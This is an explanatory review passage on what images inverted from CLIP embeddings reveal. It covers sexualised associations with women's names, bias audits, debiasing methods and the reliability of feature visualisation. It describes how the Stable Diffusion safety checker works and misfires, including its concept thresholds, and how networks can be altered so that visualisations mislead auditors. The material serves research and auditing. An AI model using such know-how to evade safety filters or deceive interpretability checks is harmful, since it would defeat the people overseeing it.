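Some names don't fit the averages. With OpenAI's model, one woman's name produced only 9 flagged images, and two of the men's names produced more. The paper's table misspells her name, and if the prompt was also misspelt, that might have weakened the association, although the same name produced 50 flagged images with the LAION-400M model. With the LAION-2B model, one man's name produced 25 flagged images, more than four of the five women's names did.

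Comparing each woman's name with each man's gives 20 pairs per model. Counting a tie as half, the woman's name had more flagged images in 17.5 pairs with OpenAI's model, all 20 with the LAION-400M model and 13 with the LAION-2B model. If gender made no difference, the expected count would be about 10. The pattern is clear for two models and weak for the third, but nine names are a small sample, and Kazemi and colleagues don't explain how they chose them.

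Partial nudity also appeared in many of the pictures for "A successful female student in university", though nothing in the phrase suggests it. Kazemi and colleagues noticed this by eye and give no count. CLIP may associate female students with such images, or a search that keeps increasing the match with "female" may exaggerate whatever distinguishes women's bodies from men's. Inverting "a woman" and "a successful male student in university" as well, and counting nudity the same way for all three phrases, would help to separate these explanations.

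### What the safety checker measures

The safety checker doesn't detect nudity directly. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from its code that it encodes the image with CLIP ViT-L/14 and compares the result with the stored text embeddings $c_1,\dots,c_{17}$ of 17 sexual concepts. It flags the image if

$$\cos(V(x),c_k)>\tau_k\quad\text{for any } k$$

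The thresholds $\tau_k$ are between 0.18 and 0.22, which is low given that a photograph and an unrelated caption have a similarity of about 0.15 in the modality-gap measurements, although those used a different CLIP model. Inversion can also move an image's embedding towards text in general. If part of that shift carries over to the checker's encoder, similarity to all 17 concepts could rise together and cross a threshold even if the picture has no sexual content. Measuring the flagged pictures' similarity to unrelated phrases would test this.

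Rando and colleagues show that the checker wrongly flags some abstract images. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, found that it also wrongly flags pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts. They measured how often it flags harmless photographs:

| Harmless photographs | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Google Conceptual Captions | 5.5% | 4.1% |
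| MS-COCO | 1.2% | 1.2% |

On photographs without people, the rate was 1.1%. So the checker's own gender bias, at least on real photographs, is much too small to explain the difference between 66 and 14 flagged images. But the checker flagged inverted pictures of men about three times as often as it flagged photographs in the harder of the two collections. Either some of these inverted pictures were sexual, or the checker makes more mistakes on inverted images.

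The checker's mistakes can also be specific to one person. Rando and colleagues generated 15 images of a well-known politician jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. None was explicit, but the checker blocked 8. It blocked none when they replaced the name with another politician's, an actress's, "a man" or "a woman". A recognisable face can therefore trigger the checker if CLIP associates that person with sexual content. For the nine names, a flag might be evidence of a real association in CLIP but not that the picture itself is sexual. Kazemi and colleagues inspected the pictures and describe some as sexual, but their counts come only from the checker.

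### "A beautiful landscape"

Some harmless phrases about other subjects also produced flagged pictures, including "The map of the African continent", "A scientist conducting groundbreaking research" and "A beautiful landscape". For the landscape phrase, the checker flagged pictures from three different random starts.

Offensive words were among the 20 words nearest to the inverted image in CLIP's embedding space, but not among the phrase's own neighbours, where Kazemi and colleagues had suspected they would be. The phrase's position among other words therefore doesn't explain the flagged picture. The search itself moved the image close to offensive words.

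The list of offensive words looks more like an effect of the search than a sign that CLIP associates landscapes with sexual images. Most of the words are insults rather than sexual descriptions, and nine of the 20 entries contain "head". CLIP's training data probably included few images captioned with these compound insults, so their embeddings may depend more on spelling than on meaning. Roughly 1,900 of the words the researchers searched also came from lists of obscenities, insults and body parts, which made offensive matches easier to find but doesn't explain why they dominated. CLIP might still associate landscapes with sexual images, since outdoor scenes are a common setting for nude photographs and rounded hills can resemble a body.

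The paper doesn't report how often the checker flags inverted images for a broad set of neutral phrases, so readers can't tell whether landscapes are unusual. One could estimate the rate by inverting a few hundred ordinary captions and having people inspect every flagged picture.

### Sexual associations in ordinary use

Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that they use generative methods to draw conclusions about CLIP, which people don't normally use to generate images. They also note that the behaviour they found may not occur when CLIP is used in other ways. Tests on real photographs are therefore especially useful, because they involve no search.

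Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, tested eight of OpenAI's CLIP models and one trained on LAION-400M. They collected non-sexual photographs of male and female scientists, doctors and chief executives, with 20 of each gender per profession. For each photograph $x$, they compared its similarity to sexual descriptions, $A$, with its similarity to descriptions of the profession, $B$:

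$$s(x)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(V(x),T(a))-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(V(x),T(b))$$

They then compared the average $s$ for women with that for men and divided the difference by the standard deviation. Women scored significantly higher for business in eight of the nine models, for medicine in seven and for science in three. The largest effect was 1.20 standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large. The women were not famous and the photographs were not sexual, so this supports a general association that doesn't depend on particular celebrities or distorted images.

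In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues used standardised photographs of ten women, each showing the same emotions when fully clothed and when partly clothed. Seven of the nine models associated anger more strongly with the fully clothed women, and five did so for sadness. The association affected the output of at least one working application, a captioning program built on CLIP, which used words for emotions less than half as often for the partly clothed women.

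### From the pictures to the training data

Kazemi and colleagues infer that OpenAI's training data were not carefully curated and probably contain a considerable amount of sexual material. Distances in CLIP's embedding space, measured without optimising an image, give this some support. The words closest to the name with 94 flagged images include many sexual terms. The researchers also encoded an ordinary internet photograph of that woman and found several sexual words among the 200 closest to it.

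But the evidence from nearby words is limited. The paper lists these words for only two of the nine names in the counts, and the man's list contains some swear words but hardly any sexual terms. Publicity for an erotic film could also place an actor's name near sexual words, even if the training data contained no pornography.

*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), an audit of LAION-400M, provides more direct evidence. It found that harmless search terms with even a slight connection to women returned pornographic images. Some were doctored pictures of famous women, which could lead a model to link a woman's name to sexual images even if she had never appeared in any.

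The search tool for LAION-400M relied on CLIP, so Birhane and colleagues considered whether CLIP had caused some of these results. They also searched the captions directly for particular words, which requires no model. Of the 37,769 captions containing "Latina", 28% had a sexual term in the caption or the web address, as did 16% of the 16,766 containing "nun". These shares are probably too high, because the list of sexual terms included words with innocent uses, such as "hot" and "adult". They still indicate that the dataset contained much more sexual material than the CLIP-based search alone could establish.

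LAION-400M includes only image-text pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.3, so it is not fully independent of OpenAI's model, although it is not OpenAI's own dataset. If CLIP already associated a woman's name with sexual images, pairs combining the two were more likely to pass this filter. A second model trained on the filtered data could then learn the same association.

The number of flagged inversions can't serve as a direct estimate of how much objectionable material a training set contains. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) audited LAION-400M and the English part of LAION-2B, and Kazemi and colleagues cite it as finding 12% more hateful content as the collection grew. Yet the model trained on LAION-2B produced fewer than half as many flagged images for the women's names as the model trained on LAION-400M. Hateful text and sexual images are different problems, though, and the models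 may differ in ways other than their data.

### Removing the associations

Kazemi and colleagues suggest that makers of image generators should look for the source of sexual content in the text encoder as well as in the later stages. *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) takes this approach by sanitising the prompt's embedding before generation. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) leaves CLIP frozen, because retraining it would take a lot of computation, and passes its text embeddings through a small network that rearranges them for safety. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) addresses social bias by correcting CLIP while it is in use.

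Safe-CLIP, which Poppi and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead fine-tunes CLIP to remove unsafe concepts from both its text and image embeddings. D'Orazio and colleagues tried it with CLIP⁻¹ and report that it blocked harmful content. They call these experiments preliminary and give no figures, so it is unclear how many phrases they tested or how much the other pictures changed.

Safe-CLIP could also help locate the cause of a flagged picture. A researcher could replace only the text encoder with the Safe-CLIP version, then only the image encoder, provided the original and Safe-CLIP encoders still work together. For the name with many sexual neighbours, replacing the text encoder should clearly change the picture if the association is in the name's embedding. For "A beautiful landscape", it should matter much less, because the phrase's neighbours are already harmless. People would need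 to judge the pictures, since the usual safety checker could again mistake an unnatural image for a sexual one.

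## How far the images can be trusted as evidence

An inverted image can match its phrase closely and still be a poor guide to how CLIP treats photographs. Most tests of this problem use feature visualisations of single units in image classifiers rather than of phrases. They are still relevant because the phrase's embedding stays fixed during a search, so the score $f(x)=\cos(V(x),T(p))$ is a single number computed from the pixels, like a unit's activation. Mathematical results about maximising such a number apply directly to phrases, but experiments on a particular classifier only suggest what might happen in CLIP.

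### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant images. They demonstrated this by adding a small circuit to Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. Let $F$ be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and $D$ that of one that responds to doughnuts. A small extra network classifies the input, giving $E=1$ for a natural image and $E=0$ for an image from any stage of an optimisation. A new unit then computes

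$$A=\max(0,\,D-kE)+\max(0,\,F+kE-k)$$

where $k$ is at least as large as $D$ and $F$ ever become. For a photograph, $E=1$, so the first term is zero and $A=F$. During an optimisation, $E=0$, so the second term is zero and $A=D$. The new unit responds to feathers in photographs, but a search that maximises it draws a doughnut. With a fixed pattern in place of $D$, the search drew the Mona Lisa. Geirhos and colleagues altered every unit in the last layer in this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

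Their second method needs no detector. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay at zero for photographs and switch on only when the activation exceeds the level photographs reach. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy. The method also worked on an adversarially robust ResNet-50, though accuracy fell by 0.14 percentage points. CLIP can be manipulated too. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) altered the picture for an "assault rifle" feature in CLIP ViT-L/14.

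However, people who study CLIP seldom have reason to suspect tampering, because OpenAI released its weights in 2021 and researchers can check that a downloaded copy is identical to the release. A fine-tuned copy from an unknown source deserves more suspicion. Geirhos and colleagues accept that their scenario may rarely be plausible and present the altered networks mainly as a proof of concept. For an untampered model, these networks show only that normal behaviour on photographs doesn't guarantee a faithful visualisation. But the paper also has an experimental result and a mathematical one that don't depend on bad intent.

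### Different paths through the network

The experiment used an unmodified Inception-V1. If an optimised picture of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do, in the middle of the network as well as at the end. Geirhos and colleagues measured the rank correlation $r$ between two images' activations in each layer and rescaled it:

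$$s=\frac{r_{\text{optimised}}-r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{different}}$ compares photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{optimised}}$ compares photographs with optimised images of the same class. A full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the comparison used a sample of ten classes, with ten optimised images for each.

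In the first two thirds of the network, $s$ was close to 0, meaning that activations for photographs of cats resembled activations for optimised cats about as much as they resembled activations for photographs of pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the optimised images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

The researchers repeated the test with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes, to check whether any unfamiliar image would fail it. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same unfamiliar class resembled each other more than optimised images resembled photographs of the same ImageNet class. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result, though an optimised image may be much further from a typical photograph than any of these were.

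The reply about good intent does not undermine this result, but the result covers only one classifier and one visualisation method. A researcher could run the same test on CLIP with inverted images for "a lighthouse", photographs of lighthouses and photographs of other things. A low $s$ would be a serious problem in the layers that respond to objects and their parts. It would matter little in the earliest layers, because a drawing and a photograph can share a subject without sharing fine texture.

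A high $s$ would not prove that the picture is faithful. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the unit might produce a realistic cow on grass, which would get a high $s$. Some newer methods should also score well almost by design. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images. It reports that people found the results easier to understand than earlier visualisations, but part of that improvement may come from the reference images, which act as an image prior.

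### What the best image leaves undetermined

The mathematical result concerns prediction. Suppose a researcher knows which images have the highest and lowest possible similarity to "a lighthouse", knows both scores, and wants to predict the scores of other images. Guessing the midpoint every time gives an error of at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule and any scoring function $f$, there is a function $g$ with the same best and worst images and the same two scores, for which the rule's error on some image is at least

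$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

If the scores run from −0.1 to 0.6, this is 0.35. A photograph typically scores only about 0.15 higher with its own caption than with a random one, so the guarantee is useless in practice. There is also no rule guaranteed to tell whether a new image's score is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The theorem still holds if $f$ and $g$ must both be neural networks that minimise a training error. Full prediction is possible only for very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight-line function of a single input. Knowing a limit on how fast the score can change with the pixels helps only if that limit is strict. The negative result still applies whenever the score's average slope from the worst image to the best is at most half the limit. Robust encoders have lower limits than ordinary ones, but nothing in their training makes the average slope exceed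 half the limit.

This worst-case result shows that a function as awkward as $g$ exists, not that CLIP's training is likely to produce one, and Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open. The argument also applies to the real photographs with the highest scores, so it gives no reason to prefer them to optimised images. It limits only what someone can infer from the extreme images alone, and a researcher with the encoder can compute any photograph's score directly. The best use of an inverted image is therefore to suggest which photographs to test, in line with the paper's advice to use visualisations for exploring rather than confirming.

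### Do the images help people predict a unit's response?

The theorem does not rule out that people can predict well in practice, and several experiments have tested whether they do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants reference images, either optimised or real, that activate a unit of Inception-V1 strongly or weakly, and asked them which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. The first experiment had 10 participants and the second had 23.

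Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the claim that optimised images isolate the cause of a response. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a different place in each with a grey or coloured square. Participants had to choose which copy would activate the unit more. The study recruited 323 crowd workers and analysed data from 50 in each of five conditions. Two of the researchers also took part.

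| Task | Optimised images | Real images | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| The same, with a single reference image | 65% | 73% | Not applicable |
| Choose between two covered versions | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Guessing would score 50% in every row. The optimised images clearly contained useful information, but real images were better in the first task and equally good in the second, so the supposed advantage of optimisation in revealing causes didn't appear. People who saw real images in the first task were also faster and more confident, and experts did no better than lay participants. In the second task, people could have scored 63% without the optimised images by always choosing the version with the main object uncovered, only four points less than they scored with them.

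*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to nine networks, including two CLIP models, with more than 1,900 participants. Participants were about 80% accurate with real images, and did worse with optimised ones in every network where the researchers compared the two. Optimised images helped more for an adversarially robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary version, but still far less than real images. When the researchers made the task slightly harder by using photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance in both networks tested, including a CLIP ResNet-50. They made no optimised images for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method, so the result doesn't cover the encoders that most inversion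 studies use.

These accuracies probably overstate how well people understood the units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT-B/32, apparently because they could use the weakly activating images to rule out one answer. This shortcut can't fully explain why real images did better, because they also did better when participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weak ones.

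A better visualisation method can make optimised images more helpful. In an experiment with 174 people that compared MACO with the Fourier method, the choice of method made a difference. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that reports the same experiment, found that the network mattered too. The units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a named class, so they resemble phrases more closely than hidden units do. But the experiment didn't compare the optimised images with real photographs.

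Phrases also differ from units in that anyone who studies an inverted image already knows the phrase, whereas participants in these studies had no name for the unit. A suitable experiment would ask people to predict which of two photographs CLIP rates closer to the phrase. One group would see only the phrase, another would also see inverted images, and a third would also see the closest real photographs. If the second group did no better than the first, the inverted images would have added nothing to people's understanding of CLIP's scores, even if they were recognisable.

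### Retrieval, decoding and sparse autoencoders

Retrieving the closest photographs is the simplest alternative. It also takes little compute, because encoding 50,000 photographs requires about as many encoder passes as making one picture with the example settings for Kazemi and colleagues' recipe, and the stored embeddings can be reused for every phrase. The results are natural images, so they show what CLIP scores highly in the kind of input it normally receives, without features exaggerated by an optimiser or smoothed by an image prior.

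Retrieval can find only what the collection contains. The collection may have no castle held up by balloons, and if all its lighthouses stand by the sea, the results can't show whether the sea contributes to the score. Pixel optimisation can combine features freely and leave the sea out. Real photographs can also contain adversarial patterns if somebody has added them. Croce and colleagues used image-to-image retrieval to detect unsafe pictures, and ordinary CLIP recognised 91.6% of them. After barely visible adversarial changes to the pixels, it recognised 4.2%, while the FARE copy recognised 75.0%.

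A trained decoder such as unCLIP can show what the encoder disregards, because the pictures it makes from one image embedding differ in those details. If decoding the embedding of a photograph of a dog facing left produces dogs facing either way, the embedding probably didn't specify the direction. A single optimised picture has to show one direction, and nothing in it indicates that the choice was arbitrary. Decoded pictures are also more natural. *CoSy* (2024) compared generated images with photographs for 50 classes and found that the two activated the matching output units of image classifiers to a similar degree, though this is a weaker test than comparing every layer.

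For a phrase, unCLIP needs a prior, an additional module that converts the text embedding into an image embedding. The prior and the decoder can both add details that CLIP doesn't associate with the phrase, so, as with any trained generator, it is hard to tell which details come from CLIP. unCLIP also requires a decoder trained for the encoder in question. To improve CLIP using such decoders, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025, *un²CLIP*) relied on two existing ones and had to train a third for SigLIP. Pixel optimisation needs only the encoder's weights, so a researcher can run it on a new model as soon as the weights are released.

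Sparse autoencoders look inside the encoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an internal vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$h\approx b+\sum_{i\in S} z_i\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is a direction, or feature, and $z_i$ is its strength. Colin and colleagues trained a dictionary of these features for each of six vision transformers, including CLIP ViT-B/16, on the patch vectors of 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. Their CLIP dictionary had 7,680 features, and at most 38 could be active for any patch. Unlike an optimised picture, a dictionary can show which separate features are active in an ordinary photograph and where.

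The features have no names, however, so people have to work out their meaning from images. Colin and colleagues showed 377 participants an optimised MACO picture for each feature, nine real photographs that activate it and maps of where it was active. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph. The median score, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, was 79.7 for CLIP and 71.4 for SigLIP, compared with 86 for a transformer of the same size trained on class labels. Others described the features in their own words, and their descriptions also agreed less for CLIP than for the label-trained model. Participants saw the optimised and real images together, so the study doesn't show which kind helped.

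A dictionary learned from ImageNet patches may also lack a feature for something that matters to an unusual phrase. Another problem is that its features describe patches, whereas a phrase's embedding lies in the shared text-image space. Pixel optimisation avoids both problems by using the phrase's embedding directly as its target. A sparse autoencoder could still help check the resulting images by listing the features active in an inverted image and in photographs of the same subject. Features found only in the inverted image would be suspect.

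### Checking one phrase: "a lighthouse"

Suppose the first few inverted images for "a lighthouse" show waves, and a researcher suspects that OpenAI's ViT-B/32 associates the phrase with the sea. The waves might instead appear because they are easy for the search to draw, because the image prior favours them, or because they raise CLIP's score for any tall building outdoors. The following procedure, which uses "a bell tower" as the control phrase, can separate these explanations.

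1. **Write down the prediction.** If the association is real, photographs of the sea should match "a lighthouse" better than inland photographs do, even with no lighthouse in them. The researcher records this, and what would count as failure, before making more pictures.
2. **Use many seeds and two priors.** Make 50 pictures with Fourier coefficients and 50 with the stacked layers of Direct Ascent Synthesis, each from a new random start, with one encoder and no additional phrases. If all 50 from one prior show the sea, the true rate for such searches is at least 94%, at the 95% confidence level.
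3. **Repeat with the control phrase.** Make another 100 pictures for "a bell tower" with the same settings. People who don't know the phrases then sort all 200 pictures into "sea", "no sea" and "unclear", because a CLIP model might share the association under test.
4. **Score the pictures with another encoder.** Encode each one, unaltered, with an open CLIP model trained on other data. Subtract its average similarity to 100 unrelated captions from its similarity to its own phrase, and compare the result with that of real photographs of the subject. If the pictures score close to zero, they mostly exploit quirks of the first encoder, and their waves are weak evidence.
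5. **Find the nearest real images.** Retrieve the 100 photographs closest to "a lighthouse" from a collection that nobody filtered with CLIP. Compare the share that show the sea with the share among all the lighthouse photographs in the collection. If 90% of the closest photographs show it but only 60% of all lighthouse photographs do, that supports the association. If both figures are 90%, the result reflects the collection.
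6. **Test the prediction.** Collect 100 photographs of the sea and 100 inland scenes, none with a lighthouse or a bell tower, and match them for brightness and amount of sky.

For the last step, let $g(x)$ be how much better a photograph matches the phrase than the control:

$$g(x)=\cos\big(V(x),T(\text{a lighthouse})\big)-\cos\big(V(x),T(\text{a bell tower})\big)$$

The prediction is that

$$D=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{sea}}g(x)-\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{inland}}g(x)$$

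is clearly above zero. Subtracting the control removes any general tendency of sea photographs to match captions well. As an illustration, suppose sea photographs have an average similarity of 0.21 to "a lighthouse" and 0.17 to "a bell tower", and inland ones 0.18 and 0.17. Then $D=0.03$. If $g$ has a standard deviation of 0.02 within each group, the standard error of $D$ is about 0.003, so 200 photographs are enough to detect even a third of this effect.

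*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) applies similar logic to single neurons. It proposes a concept for a neuron, constructs inputs that contain the concept, and checks whether the neuron responds as expected.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Sea in the pictures for both phrases | The search, the priors or a general preference of the encoder |
| Sea for "a lighthouse" with one prior only | That prior, or a weak association that the other prior suppresses |
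| Sea for "a lighthouse" with both priors, but $D$ near zero | An effect of maximising, or an association that needs a lighthouse in the picture |
| Sea for "a lighthouse" with both priors, and $D$ clearly positive | An association in the encoder that also affects real photographs |
| No sea in the pictures, but $D$ clearly positive | A real association that the search missed |

In the third case, a researcher can settle the question by replacing the sea with fields in real photographs of lighthouses and measuring how far their similarity to the phrase falls. To allow for the effect of editing itself, the researcher should also replace fields with sea in photographs of inland lighthouses. If the score falls in the first set and rises in the second, the sea raises CLIP's score when a lighthouse is present. If neither changes, the test gives no evidence that the waves in the inverted images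 reflect how CLIP scores photographs.
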